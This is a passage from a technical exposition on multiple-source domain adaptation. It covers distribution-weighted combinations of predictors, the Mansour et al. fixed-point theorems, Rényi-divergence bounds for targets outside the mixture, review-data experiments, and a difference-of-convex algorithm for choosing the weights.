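L(D_λ, h_λ, f) = Σ_x D_λ(x) L( Σ_i [λ_i D_i(x) / D_λ(x)] h_i(x), f(x) )

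≤ Σ_x D_λ(x) Σ_i [λ_i D_i(x) / D_λ(x)] L(h_i(x), f(x))

= Σ_i λ_i Σ_x D_i(x) L(h_i(x), f(x))

= Σ_i λ_i L(D_i, h_i, f) ≤ ε

The first line is the definition of expected loss with the rule written out. The second uses convexity, which applies because the brackets are non-negative and sum to 1 for each x. In the third, D_λ(x) cancels and the order of the sums changes. The last line is the average of the predictors' losses on their own sources, weighted by the mixture weights, and none of these losses exceeds ε. If the three home losses are 2%, 5% and 8% and the mixture weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss in the fourth country is at most 4.1%.

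A fixed average does not produce this cancellation. With constant weights z_i, the same steps end in Σ_i z_i L(D_λ, h_i, f), which contains each predictor's loss on the whole target, including the kinds of posts it was not trained on.

The bound has no term for sampling error because the proof assumes the D_i are known exactly. Errors in estimating them add to the loss, as do targets that are only approximately mixtures of the sources. The next section covers both.

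The definition of h_λ does not use f. A labelling function is called consistent if every h_i has loss at most ε against it on source i. The true f is consistent by assumption, but usually many other functions are too, and the bound holds for all of them at once.

### Equal weights when the mixture is unknown

If the company has no idea what the mixture is, it can set every z_i to 1/k. These weights cancel, and source i's predictor counts in proportion to D_i(x) alone. The loss of this rule, h_u, is at most kε on every mixture. The 2008 paper omits the proof, but a more general one appears in a follow-up, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*. For a mixture target it reduces to

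L(D_λ, h_u, f) ≤ Σ_i Σ_x D_i(x) [ D_λ(x) / Σ_j D_j(x) ] L(h_i(x), f(x)) ≤ Σ_i L(D_i, h_i, f) ≤ kε

The first step uses convexity again. The second holds because no mixture weight exceeds 1, so D_λ(x) is at most the sum of all the D_j(x), and the bracket is therefore at most 1. For three classifiers with a loss of 5% each, the bound is 15%.

A company that roughly knows the mixture can get a better guarantee. If each true weight λ_i is at most r times the guessed weight z_i, then D_λ(x) is at most r D_z(x) for every input x. By Theorem 2, the loss of h_z on D_z is at most ε, so its loss on D_λ is at most rε. For example, if the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the company guesses 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the largest ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. With ε = 5%, the loss is then at most 6.25%. Equal weights are the only guess that keeps r from exceeding k whatever the true weights are.

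An example with two sources shows how much the choice of z can matter. The first source always produces input a, while the second produces a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9. The correct label of a is 1. The first predictor outputs 0.9 on a, and the second outputs 0 on a and the correct label on b. Each predictor has an average loss of 0.1 on its own source, because the first is always off by 0.1 and the second is off by 1 a tenth of the time.

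If z_2 is positive, the combination uses only the second predictor on b, so all the loss comes from a. On a, the shares of the first and second predictors are in the ratio z_1 to 0.1 z_2.

| Combination weights z | Output on a | Loss on the first source | Loss on the second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
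| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The loss on any mixture lies between the last two columns. With equal weights, the loss comes close to the limit of kε = 0.2 when the target is the first source alone. The second predictor has only 9% of the weight on a, but it is completely wrong there, which nearly doubles the loss.

Mansour and colleagues state that the loss of the equal-weights rule can grow in proportion to kε, and that with two sources it can reach 2ε − ε². They omit this proof as well, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose the first source produces a 90% of the time and a third input, c, 10% of the time, and its predictor is right on a and wrong on c. The second source is the same as before. On the first source, the rule is always wrong on c, which adds 0.1 to the loss. Its loss on a is 0.1, which adds another 0.09 because a makes up 90% of the source. The total is 0.19,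 which equals 2ε − ε² for ε = 0.1. With three sources and ε = 5%, the same construction gives a loss of about 14%, against the limit of 15%.

### One rule for every mixture

In the table, moving weight to the first source lowers the worst loss towards 0.1, the larger of the two home losses. More generally, Theorem 7 of the 2008 paper shows that for any f and any δ > 0, there is a z for which a slightly modified h_z has loss at most ε + δ on every mixture. In the company's case, this lowers the limit from 15% to just over 5%.

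Mansour and colleagues first prove a weaker result by treating the problem as a zero-sum game. Nature picks a source D_i, the learner picks z, and the learner's loss is L(D_i, h_z, f). If nature picks its source at random with known probabilities μ_i, the learner can play z = μ and, by Theorem 2, have an average loss of at most ε. The minimax theorem then implies that the learner has a single random strategy that does equally well whichever source nature picks. This step requires the learner to have finitely many choices, so the proof restricts z to a fine grid, which adds an arbitrarily small δ to the loss bound. Because the loss is convex, the learner can average the outputs of the rules h_z, weighted by the same probabilities, instead of picking one at random.

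The result is an average of several distribution-weighted rules, with loss at most ε + δ on every source and therefore on every mixture. Mansour and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to obtain a single rule, because averaging the outputs of two rules is not the same as averaging their weights z, and the loss is not a convex function of z.

**The smoothing term.** The theorem needs a loss that changes continuously with z, and the rule as defined can jump. In the example above, h_z(b) equals h_2(b) for every positive z_2, however small, but at z_2 = 0 the formula for h_z(b) is 0/0. The modified rule adds a little of the uniform distribution U over all inputs:

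h_z^η(x) = Σ_i [ (z_i D_i(x) + η U(x)/k) / (Σ_j z_j D_j(x) + η U(x)) ] h_i(x)

For any η > 0, the denominator is positive, so the jump disappears. If an input has zero probability under every source with positive weight, the rule outputs the unweighted average of all the predictors.

**The fixed point.** Write L_i for the loss of h_z^η on source i, and γ for the average Σ_j z_j L_j. Both depend on z. Pick a small η′ > 0 and replace each weight z_i by

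φ_i(z) = (z_i L_i + η′/k) / (γ + η′)

The new weights are positive and sum to 1. Apart from the small terms in η′, a source gains weight if its loss is above the average and loses weight if it is below. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The possible weights z form such a set, so for some z every φ_i(z) equals z_i. Multiplying out and dividing by z_i gives

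L_i = γ + η′ − η′/(k z_i) ≤ γ + η′

No source has a loss noticeably above the average, and only a source with a tiny weight can have a loss well below it. For η′ = 0.01 and negligible η, the example with inputs a and b has a fixed point of this kind at about z = (0.95, 0.05), where the losses are 0.105 and 0.010 and γ is 0.1.

**Why the common value is small.** Nothing in the last step used the form of the rule, so it works for fixed averages too. In the counterexample it leads to equal weights, where both sources have a loss of 1/2. The losses are equal and useless. What makes the distribution-weighted rule different is that γ, the average of the source losses with weights z, is also the loss of h_z^η on the mixture D_z. And for that mixture z is the choice that Theorem 2 recommends. The proof of Theorem 2 goes through with the smoothing term, which adds at most ηM:

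γ = L(D_z, h_z^η, f) ≤ Σ_i z_i L(D_i, h_i, f) + ηM ≤ ε + ηM

The actual target doesn't have to resemble D_z. For any mixture weights λ,

L(D_λ, h_z^η, f) = Σ_i λ_i L_i ≤ γ + η′ ≤ ε + ηM + η′

Setting η = δ/(2M) and η′ = δ/2 makes the right-hand side ε + δ, and this proves the theorem.

### Why the proof gives no method

Applying the map φ requires knowing the loss of h_z^η on each source, and that loss depends on f. The company has its classifiers and input distributions but no labels, so it cannot check whether a given z is a fixed point.

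The best z can change with f. Suppose the correct score for input a in the example is 0.8 instead of 1. The first predictor is still off by 0.1 on its own source. The second is now off by 0.8 on a tenth of the inputs from its own source, for a loss of 0.08. Both losses are still within ε = 0.1, and the distributions and predictors are the same, so a learner without labels cannot tell the two cases apart. But on the first source, equal weights now have a loss of 0.018 and z = (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0.09. With a correct score of 1, the losses were 0.18 and 0.11. Weights near (1, 0) are safe in both cases here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such weights exist in general, because its z may depend on f.

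Even with f known, finding the fixed point could be slow. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017) note in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* that for any general method that evaluates the map, the number of evaluations needed can grow exponentially with k and with the number of digits required. They and others later found practical algorithms that use the form of the rule. A later section describes these algorithms.

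Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) apply the same kind of argument to language models in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*. They combine frozen models, each trained on its own dataset, and look for one combination that works on every mixture of the datasets. They measure error by relative entropy, which is zero when a model's probabilities match the data's. If the datasets have no texts in common, fixed weights give an error of at least log k on some dataset, even if each model is perfect on its own dataset. For weights that depend on the text, they prove that a good combination exists using Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, and they too call the result non-constructive.

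Their guarantee is weaker than Theorem 7 in one respect, because a generative model's probabilities must sum to 1 over all texts. With three datasets that don't overlap, any model gives at least one of them a total probability of at most a third, so its error on that dataset is at least log 3. The bound for the combined model therefore falls to the worst single model's error when the target is an even blend of non-overlapping datasets, but not when the target is one dataset alone. A classifier doesn't have this problem, because it can be certain about one post without becoming less certain about another.

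### A guarantee for every consistent labelling function

The company doesn't know f, so it wants a single z that works for every consistent labelling function. Mansour and colleagues prove that, for losses that obey the triangle inequality, some z has a loss of at most 3ε + δ for every such function and every mixture.

The reason is that two consistent labelling functions f and f′ can't be far apart. On source i, both are within ε of the same predictor h_i, so

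L(D_i, f, f′) ≤ L(D_i, f, h_i) + L(D_i, h_i, f′) ≤ 2ε

Averaging over the sources gives L(D_λ, f, f′) ≤ 2ε for every mixture. (The paper reaches the same inequality by way of h_λ and Theorem 2.) Now take any consistent f and the z that Theorem 7 provides for it. If the true labelling function is f′, then

L(D_λ, h_z^η, f′) ≤ L(D_λ, h_z^η, f) + L(D_λ, f, f′) ≤ (ε + δ) + 2ε

This version needs no labels in principle. Whether a function is consistent depends only on the D_i, the h_i and ε, so a learner with unlimited computing power could search for a consistent function and compute the fixed point for it. The search is infeasible in practice because the inputs include every possible post.

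The result on consistent functions improves on equal weights only when there are at least four sources. The equal-weights rule does not depend on f either, and with k sources its loss is at most kε for every consistent labelling function. That is 2ε for two sources and 3ε for the company's three, both below the 3ε + δ bound. Squared loss violates the triangle inequality, but its square root, the root-mean-square error, obeys it. The same argument then gives a bound of roughly 9ε for squared loss, so equal weights have the better guarantee for up to nine sources.

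Mansour and colleagues say they could not prove a bound close to ε for all consistent functions together. Their paper contains no example that rules out such a bound.

### The Amazon review experiment

Mansour and colleagues tested the rule on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, with 2,000 reviews in each domain. They trained one predictor per domain to predict a review's rating (1 to 5) from the presence or absence of about 4,000 common words, and they measured squared error. They modeled the input distributions with a unigram language model, which treats a review as a series of independently drawn words.

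In the first test, the target was an even mixture of the four domains. Each of 20 random splits held out 600 reviews, 150 from each domain, and left 1,850 per domain for training. The single-domain predictors did poorly on the mixture. The distribution-weighted rule had a lower error than the fixed average, and its error was no higher than the largest home error among the single-domain predictors, as Theorem 2 implies. A second test mixed two domains at a time, books with kitchen goods and DVDs with electronics, and varied the proportions in steps of 10%. The distribution-weighted rule again had a lower error than the fixed average and the single-domain predictors.

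In all these tests they set z to the true mixture weights. The experiment therefore supports Theorem 2, which covers known mixtures, but does not test Theorem 7. Hoffman and colleagues left this version of the rule out of their comparison on the same data. In their 2018 paper, they call it "not a real solution" because it uses the unknown λ.

Knowing λ may have helped less than expected. If each word of a 100-word review is on average 10% more probable under one domain's language model than under another's, the whole review is about 14,000 times more probable. The rule then gives almost all the weight to one predictor, so even a ninefold error in the ratio of the weights z makes no practical difference. The choice of z matters most for inputs that are common in several sources, like input a in the worked example.

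Hoffman and colleagues computed z without reference to the target and used that one z throughout. These are the mean squared errors in their 2017 paper:

| Test reviews | That domain's own predictor | Fixed average, equal weights | Distribution-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1.73 | 1.86 | 1.72 |
| DVDs | 1.78 | 1.84 | 1.78 |
| Electronics | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.49 |
| Kitchen goods | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.45 |
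| All four equally | – | 1.74 | 1.61 |

Here ε is the largest home error, 1.78. The distribution-weighted rule's error stays within ε on every row, as Theorem 7 suggests, although the theorem assumes exact input distributions and these were estimates. The fixed average's error exceeds ε on books and on DVDs, but it is much smaller than in the two-input counterexample, presumably because predictors trained on different products still agree about most reviews. On the even mixture, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.27 stars for the distribution-weighted rule and 1.32 for the average.

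## When the target is not a mixture of the sources

The guarantees for combined predictors hold only if the target's input distribution is exactly a mixture of the sources' distributions, and few real targets meet this condition. Suppose half the posts in each of the company's three countries are in slang, whatever the topic. The fourth country's topics are an even blend of the other three countries' topics, but 80% of its posts are in slang. In any mixture of the sources, only 50% of posts are in slang. The nearest mixture gives each country equal weight, which matches the fourth country's topics but not its share of slang.

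In their 2009 paper, Mansour and colleagues extended their results to targets that are not mixtures of the sources. They start from the low loss on the nearest mixture and bound how much higher the loss can be on the target. The bound depends on the Rényi divergence, which measures how far the target is from that mixture.

### Rényi divergence

For each input x, take the ratio D_T(x)/D_λ(x), which is how much more common x is in the target than in the mixture. In the example it is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for slang posts and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the others. The Rényi divergence is a kind of average of these ratios over the target's inputs. A number ρ, the order, sets how much the large ratios count:

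d_ρ(D_T ‖ D_λ) = [ Σ_x D_T(x) (D_T(x)/D_λ(x))^(ρ−1) ]^(1/(ρ−1))

Strictly, the divergence is the logarithm of d_ρ, but the bounds use d_ρ itself. (Most papers write α for the order.)

At order 2, d is the ordinary average of the ratio, here 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36. At order 1, defined as a limit of the formula, d is the geometric average, here 1.21, and the logarithm of d is the relative entropy. At order infinity, d is the largest ratio, 1.6.

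If the two distributions are equal, d is 1 at every order. Otherwise it is greater than 1 and never decreases as the order increases. It is also not symmetric. Swapping the target and the mixture in the example changes the order-2 value from 1.36 to 1.56.

### From the mixture to the target

Let s = (ρ−1)/ρ, which is 0 at order 1, 1/2 at order 2 and 1 at order infinity. For any predictor h whose loss never exceeds M, and any order above 1, Lemma 1 of the 2009 paper states that

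L(D_T, h, f) ≤ [ d_ρ(D_T ‖ D_λ) L(D_λ, h, f) ]^s M^(1−s)

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which for non-negative u and v gives

Σ_x u(x) v(x) ≤ [ Σ_x u(x)^ρ ]^(1/ρ) [ Σ_x v(x)^(1/s) ]^s

Let u(x) = D_T(x)/D_λ(x)^s and v(x) = D_λ(x)^s L(h(x), f(x)). The powers of D_λ cancel in the product, so the left-hand side is the target loss. Since sρ = ρ−1, the first bracket on the right is Σ_x D_T(x)^ρ / D_λ(x)^(ρ−1), and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives d_ρ^s. The second bracket is the average of L^(1/s) over the mixture. No loss exceeds M, so L^(1/s) is at most L times M^(1/s − 1). Averaging this bound over the mixture and raising the result to the power s gives the remaining two factors.

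The bound is a weighted geometric average of two numbers: the mixture loss multiplied by d, and M, the worst possible loss. Lower orders give more weight to M.

### The bounds for known and unknown targets

If the company knows the target's input distribution, it can find the mixture weights λ that minimise d_ρ(D_T ‖ D_λ) and use them in the distribution-weighted rule from the previous section. That rule, h_λ, has loss at most ε on the mixture D_λ. The lemma then gives

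L(D_T, h_λ, f) ≤ [ d_ρ(D_T ‖ D_λ) ε ]^s M^(1−s)

Choosing λ requires neither labels nor the predictors. With ε = 0.05 and M = 1, the bound for the fourth country is √(1.36 × 0.05) = 0.26 at order 2 and 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.08 at order infinity.

If the target is unknown, the company can use the single rule that has loss at most ε + δ on every mixture, including whichever one is nearest to the target. The bound is therefore the same with ε + δ in place of ε, though the proof still doesn't give the combination weights.

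The 2009 paper includes a cruder rule that needs no weights. For each input, it uses only the predictor from the source where that input is most common. If no input is more than c times as common in the target as in the source chosen for it, the loss on the target is at most c times the sum of the predictors' losses on their own sources. In the example, c is at most 1.6, so if three classifiers each have 5% loss on their own source, the loss on the target is at most 24%.

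### Which order to use

The bound holds at every order above 1, so one can compute it at several orders and keep the lowest value. The table shows this for two targets, with ε = 0.05 and M = 1. In the first, slang makes up 50% of the nearest mixture and 80% of the target. In the second, a rare dialect makes up 0.01% of the nearest mixture and 1% of the target, and posts are otherwise alike.

| Order | Power of ε | d for slang | Bound for slang | d for dialect | Bound for dialect |
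|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limit) | 0 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.36 | 0.26 | 1.98 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 1.51 | 0.13 | 31.6 | 1.44 |
| Infinity | 1 | 1.60 | 0.08 | 100 | 5.00 |

Low orders keep d small, but they also make the bound shrink more slowly as ε falls. At order 2, the company must cut its classifiers' loss to a quarter to halve the bound. At order 1, the power on ε is zero, so even near-perfect classifiers get no guarantee. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) uses the same inequality to limit how much a data release can reveal about one person. It describes this trade-off and chooses the order separately for each problem.

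For slang, the bound of order infinity is the tightest, and the loss on the target can equal it. This happens if the combined classifier is wrong on 10% of slang posts and on nothing else, which gives a loss of 5% on the mixture and 8% on the target. For the dialect, a ratio of 100 makes the bound of order infinity useless, and the tightest bound is near order 2.

Even that bound of 31% is loose. The worst case for the dialect is a rule that gets every dialect post wrong and makes the rest of its mistakes elsewhere, and its target loss would be just under 6%. The bound is higher because d_2 condenses all the ratios into one number, so the bound has to hold for every target with that value of d_2, including some whose worst-case loss is much higher. Anyone who knows both distributions in full can calculate the worst case directly.

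### How much of the bound is unavoidable

Could a cleverer rule do better? Theorem 6 of the 2009 paper limits how much. It takes the case where all the sources have the same input distribution Q and all the predictors are the same h, with 0-1 loss ε on Q. The target is then built by making every input on which h errs more common by one constant factor, and all other inputs less common. It has divergence at most d_ρ from Q, and the loss of h on it is

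[ d_ρ^(ρ−1) − 1 ]^(1/ρ) ε^s

This requires d_ρ^(ρ−1) to be at least 1 + ε, and d_ρ to be small enough that the formula does not exceed 1. For d = 1.36 at order 2 and ε = 0.05, the loss is √(0.36 × 0.05) = 0.13, about half the upper bound of 0.26.

The argument covers any reasonable combining rule because every source predictor is h. A fixed average, a distribution-weighted average and a rule that picks one predictor all return h. A rule could depart from h on some inputs, but without labels there is no way to tell whether h is wrong there. If h is right on those inputs, the change only adds errors.

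The theorem shows only that some target at this distance is bad. The slang target also has d = 1.36, but its loss cannot exceed 8%. For order 2, solving for the largest share of errors that keeps d at or below 1.36 gives an exact worst case of 18%, so neither the upper bound of 26% nor the lower bound of 13% is tight.

Mansour and colleagues call their bounds almost tight, which is fair when d is well above 1, but the gap between the bound and the true limit widens as the target approaches a mixture. When the target is a mixture, d is 1 and the true limit is 5%, but the order-2 bound is √0.05, or about 22%. Only the order-infinity bound recovers the earlier result.

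### Inputs that no source covers

Suppose one post in a million in the fourth country mentions a local party that nobody in the other three countries mentions. Every mixture of the three sources gives such posts probability zero, so the ratio is infinite, d is infinite at every order from 1 up, and the bound gives no guarantee.

A small share of such posts cannot do much harm, though, and the bound is easy to repair. If a share u of the target's posts is new, apply the lemma to the rest and charge the maximum loss for the new ones:

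target loss ≤ (1−u) × (bound for the covered posts) + uM

For u = 1% this adds at most one percentage point. If u is 40%, the limit is at least 40%, and the theory cannot give a lower one because no assumption constrains the predictors on those inputs. The problem is common in practice. According to *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019), real tasks violate the assumption that the sources cover the target, and most theoretical analyses give no guarantee in that case.

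The HΔH-divergence, by contrast, is large only if predictors in the class disagree about the inputs that one population lacks, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. In an example adapted from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), 2,000 points on a line alternate between the source and the target, and each predictor is a single cut-off. Two cut-offs disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equally many source and target points, so the HΔH-divergence is only 0.002. The Rényi divergence, however, is infinite because no point belongs to both populations.

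Which measure is more useful depends on the labels. If one cut-off labels all 2,000 points correctly, the joint error J is zero and the HΔH bound is excellent, while the Rényi bound gives no guarantee. But suppose every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. The populations still share a labelling function, since no point has two labels, yet a cut-off that fits the source is wrong on practically the whole target. The HΔH bound still holds only because J, which the company cannot compute, is now close to 1. The HΔH bound's advantage also depends on limiting the predictor class, and the 2019 paper notes that the advantage disappears for very flexible classes such as neural networks.

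The Rényi bounds contain no J, and in that sense Redko and colleagues are right to list them among the bounds without a term that is impossible to estimate. But d can still be hard to estimate from samples. Suppose a kind of post makes up one in a million posts in the nearest mixture and one in a thousand in the target. These posts alone add about 1 to d_2, but a sample of 10,000 posts from the mixture has a 99% chance of containing none of them. To estimate d, the company has to assume something about the form of the distributions.

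### When the input distributions are estimates

The same difficulty affects the rule, which requires the frequency of each post in each country. The company has only estimates of these frequencies, D̂_i, perhaps from a language model fitted to each country's posts. The classifiers have low loss on the true distributions D_i, but the proof requires low loss on the estimates D̂_i.

Mansour and colleagues bridge this gap by using their lemma twice. The first use moves each predictor's loss from the true source to the estimated one:

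ε̂ = max over i of [ d_ρ(D̂_i ‖ D_i) ε ]^s M^(1−s)

The second moves from the nearest mixture of estimated sources, D̂_λ, to the target:

L(D_T, h, f) ≤ [ d_ρ(D_T ‖ D̂_λ) ε̂ ]^s M^(1−s)

This is for a known target. An unknown target adds a small δ to ε̂. Each use raises ε to the power s, so the final power is s². At order 2 it is 1/4, and the fourth root of 0.05 is 0.47. The bound is therefore 47% before any factor for errors in the estimates or for the distance to the target. Lowering that to 10% would require the classifiers to have a loss of 0.01%.

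At order infinity, the limit stays linear in ε. If no estimate exceeds a post's true frequency by more than 20%, and no post is more than 1.6 times as common in the target as in the estimated mixture, the limit is 1.6 × 1.2 × 0.05, or 9.6%. But both conditions must hold for every possible post, which is very hard to guarantee from a sample.

Keeping both divergences finite also places opposing requirements on the estimates. d_ρ(D_T ‖ D̂_λ) is finite only if the estimates give some probability to every post that occurs in the target, and d_ρ(D̂_i ‖ D_i) is finite only if they give none to posts that never occur in source i. Hoffman and colleagues state that the word-pair language models and Gaussian density estimates in their experiments meet both conditions. Such models spread probability widely, which satisfies the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on the true sources,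 since a word-pair model gives some probability to strings of words that nobody would ever write.

**A correction to the 2009 bound.** Mansour and colleagues then replace the distance from the target to the estimated mixture with two distances, one from the target to the true mixtures and one from the true sources to their estimates. Their Lemma 12 does this with a kind of triangle inequality, but its last step drops a factor of (ρ−½)/(ρ−1), which is greater than 1. Three normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2 show that the lemma is false as printed. At order 2, the log-divergence from the first to the third is 4, but the lemma bounds it by 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. *Renyi Differential Privacy* proves the inequality with the factor included, which gives a bound of 1.5 × 2 + 1.5 = 4.5 in this example.

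Cortes and colleagues (2020) give a bound that follows from the correct inequality. At order 2, the term for the target's distance from the true mixtures has exponent 3/4 instead of 1/2. For the slang target with perfect estimates, the limit rises from 0.58 to 0.64.

The same paper compares estimated frequencies with the source classifier from the previous section, which estimates the source of a post. Its bound grows with the fourth root of ε for kernel density estimates, which place a small bump of probability around each sampled input, but in proportion to kε for the classifier. Part of the classifier's advantage comes from the analysis, because the powers of ε match order 2 for the density estimates and order infinity for the classifier.

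The linear bound also has a factor that depends on the sample size. Suppose feature vectors have length at most 1 and the penalty on complicated classifiers has strength 0.1. At 95% confidence, this factor is about 10 for 10,000 unlabelled posts and 1.26 for a million. With three sources and ε = 0.05, the bound is then above 100% for the smaller sample and 19% for the larger, before including two more factors that depend on how well a classifier of this form can match the true probabilities. In practice, the classifier still reduced the mean squared error from 1.65 to 1.59 on an even mix of the four kinds of product review.

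### The experiments

Mansour and colleagues tested the rule on targets that are not mixtures of the sources. Their artificial data came from four round clouds of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, with centres at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A point's label was +1 if its coordinates had the same sign and −1 otherwise. One source was an even mixture of the first three clouds, and the other was an even mixture of the first, third and fourth. The target was an even mixture of all four.

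Any mixture of these sources puts a third of its weight on each of the two shared clouds, while the target puts a quarter on each. Because the clouds overlap, d is finite for both the even mixture and each source alone. If they didn't overlap, d at order 2 would be 1.125 for the even mixture and infinite for each source alone.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on each source, with 5,000 points per distribution, and repeated the experiment on 100 random datasets. Each classifier misclassified at least one whole quadrant of the target. The combination could rely on a different classifier in each quadrant. As λ varied, the combination's error followed a curve of the same shape as the Rényi divergence between the target and the mixture. This supports using the divergence to choose λ, but does not test the size of the bound.

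A test on Amazon reviews had the same structure. Both sources included reviews of electronics and kitchen goods, one also included DVDs and the other books, and the target contained all four categories equally. Each predictor was trained on 2,000 reviews, and the test set had 2,666. Over 100 random splits, the combination had a clearly lower error than either predictor alone.

In the hardest test, the target contained none of the sources' product types. Mansour and colleagues trained two predictors on 1,000 reviews each and tested them on an even mixture of the other two types:

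| Sources | Target |
|---|---|
| DVDs, books | Kitchen goods, electronics |
| Electronics, books | Kitchen goods, DVDs |
| DVDs, electronics | Books, kitchen goods |

The paper reports that the combination can also do significantly better than either predictor when the target is not a mixture of the sources. The bounds do not explain this result, since d may be enormous or infinite when the sources contain no reviews of blenders. A more likely explanation is that people praise and criticise different products in similar words, so a predictor can work on reviews unlike those it learned from. The gain may not come from the distribution weights either, because averaging two imperfect predictors often reduces squared error by itself. The paper compares the combination only with the single predictors, not with a fixed average.

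## Computing the combination weights

Mansour and colleagues proved that some z gives a low loss on every mixture, but using the distribution-weighted rule requires knowing the value of z. In 2018, Hoffman and colleagues published a practical method for finding it. The rule also requires the frequencies D_i(x), or the source classifier that Cortes and colleagues use instead.

### Label probabilities and cross-entropy

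The results so far assume that every post has one correct label. Hoffman and colleagues instead describe a source by D_i(x, y), which is how often post x occurs with label y. If 70% of raters reject a post, the label "reject" has probability 0.7 given that post. The expected loss is then an average over posts and labels. When all sources share the same label probabilities, the old proof still works, and some z has a loss of at most ε + δ on every mixture. But ε may no longer be small. On a post that splits raters 70 to 30, no predictor can have an absolute loss below 0.3. (A later section covers sources whose label probabilities differ.)

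Most classifiers output a probability h_i(x, y) for each label y and are trained to minimise cross-entropy, −log h_i(x, y). A combined predictor must then output probabilities that sum to 1. Hoffman and colleagues first analyse a rule that weights predictor i by the frequency of the pair (x, y) in source i. Under this rule, the same input x can have different weights for different labels, so the combined outputs may not sum to 1. Their normalised rule divides each combined output by the sum over all labels.

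Normalising the rule by dividing by a sum s adds log s to the loss. With shared label probabilities, D_i(x, y) is D_i(x) times a factor that is the same for every source, so this factor cancels from the weights and s differs from 1 only because of the smoothing term η. If every source gives every pair at least μ times its probability under the uniform distribution, log s is at most η/μ. (The paper's bound has an extra factor equal to the number of labels, which is unnecessary because each source predictor's probabilities sum to 1.) Since η can be arbitrarily small, the normalised rule also has a loss of at most ε + δ.

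The condition on μ is stricter than it looks. It requires every label to be possible for every post, which excludes the original case of one correct label per post. A simpler rule avoids this by using the frequency of the post alone:

h_z(x, y) = Σ_i [ z_i D_i(x) / Σ_j z_j D_j(x) ] h_i(x, y)

These probabilities always sum to 1. With shared label probabilities and the usual smoothing, the rule has the same guarantee and needs no μ. Hoffman and colleagues used it in their image experiments. The theory still requires an upper limit M on the loss, so no source predictor may give a label a probability too close to zero. A minimum probability of 0.001 makes M about 6.9.

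### The search for z

At the fixed point in the existence proof, no source's loss is noticeably above the average of the source losses weighted by z. Hoffman and colleagues turn this into a quantity to minimise:

G(z) = max over i of L(D_i, h_z) − Σ_j z_j L(D_j, h_z)

G cannot be negative, because a maximum is never below an average. The existence proof shows that G can be made as close to zero as we like, so we know the best possible value in advance and can check whether a search has reached it. Even if the search falls short, the loss on any mixture is at most ε + ηM + G(z), because the weighted average is at most ε + ηM.

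In the earlier example with inputs a and b, the weighted average is 0.1 for every positive z. G is 0.43 at z = (0.1, 0.9), 0.08 at equal weights and 0.01 at (0.9, 0.1).

The difficulty is that G is not convex in z, so a method that only moves downhill can stop at a poor solution. The rule is a ratio J/K of two linear functions of z:

J_z(x, y) = Σ_j z_j D_j(x) h_j(x, y) and K_z(x) = Σ_j z_j D_j(x)

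However, each source's excess over the average is a difference u_i − v_i of two convex functions. For cross-entropy, leaving out the smoothing term and writing D(y|x) for the shared label probabilities, they are

u_i(z) = − Σ D_i(x, y) log J_z(x, y)

v_i(z) = Σ D(y|x) K_z(x) log( K_z(x) / J_z(x, y) ) − Σ D_i(x, y) log K_z(x)

with sums over all x and y. Minus the logarithm of a linear function is convex, and so is K log(K/J), the expression inside relative entropy. Squared loss needs a trick. The loss on source i is not convex in z, but it becomes convex after adding −2M Σ D_i(x) log K_z(x), where M is the largest squared error. The same term goes into v_i, so it cancels in the difference.

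The difference-of-convex algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Take labelled examples from each source, and compute the D_i(x) and the source predictors' outputs for each one.
2. Start from any z_0, such as equal weights.
3. At the current z_t, replace each v_i by its tangent, v_i(z_t) + (z − z_t)·∇v_i(z_t).
4. Find the z that minimises the largest value of u_i(z) minus this tangent, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. The solution is z_{t+1}.
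5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the value stops falling, then compute G(z). If it is not close to zero, start again from another z_0.

A convex function never lies below its tangent, so step 4 minimises an upper bound on G that equals G at z_t. The value of G therefore never increases from one round to the next.

The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, where no small change in z lowers G to first order. One passage of the paper says it converges to a local minimum, but the general theory of such algorithms supports only convergence to a stationary point. Neither kind of point has to be the global minimum, and the paper gives no limit on the number of rounds. On two artificial datasets, G approached zero from every starting point that Hoffman and colleagues tried.

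With only three sources, the company could skip the algorithm and have a computer evaluate G for all 5,151 ways to choose the weights in steps of 0.01.

### Where the labels come from

Computing G requires labels, which the 2008 setting doesn't provide. For digit recognition, Hoffman and colleagues used 200 labelled images from each source. With a sample this small, if the true error rate is 5%, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so losses that look equal may differ by a few points.

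The weights for product reviews were computed without labelled reviews. A language model of each product type generated 10,000 sentences, and each sentence was labelled with its source's prediction. If several samples contained the same sentence, its label was the average of those sources' predictions.

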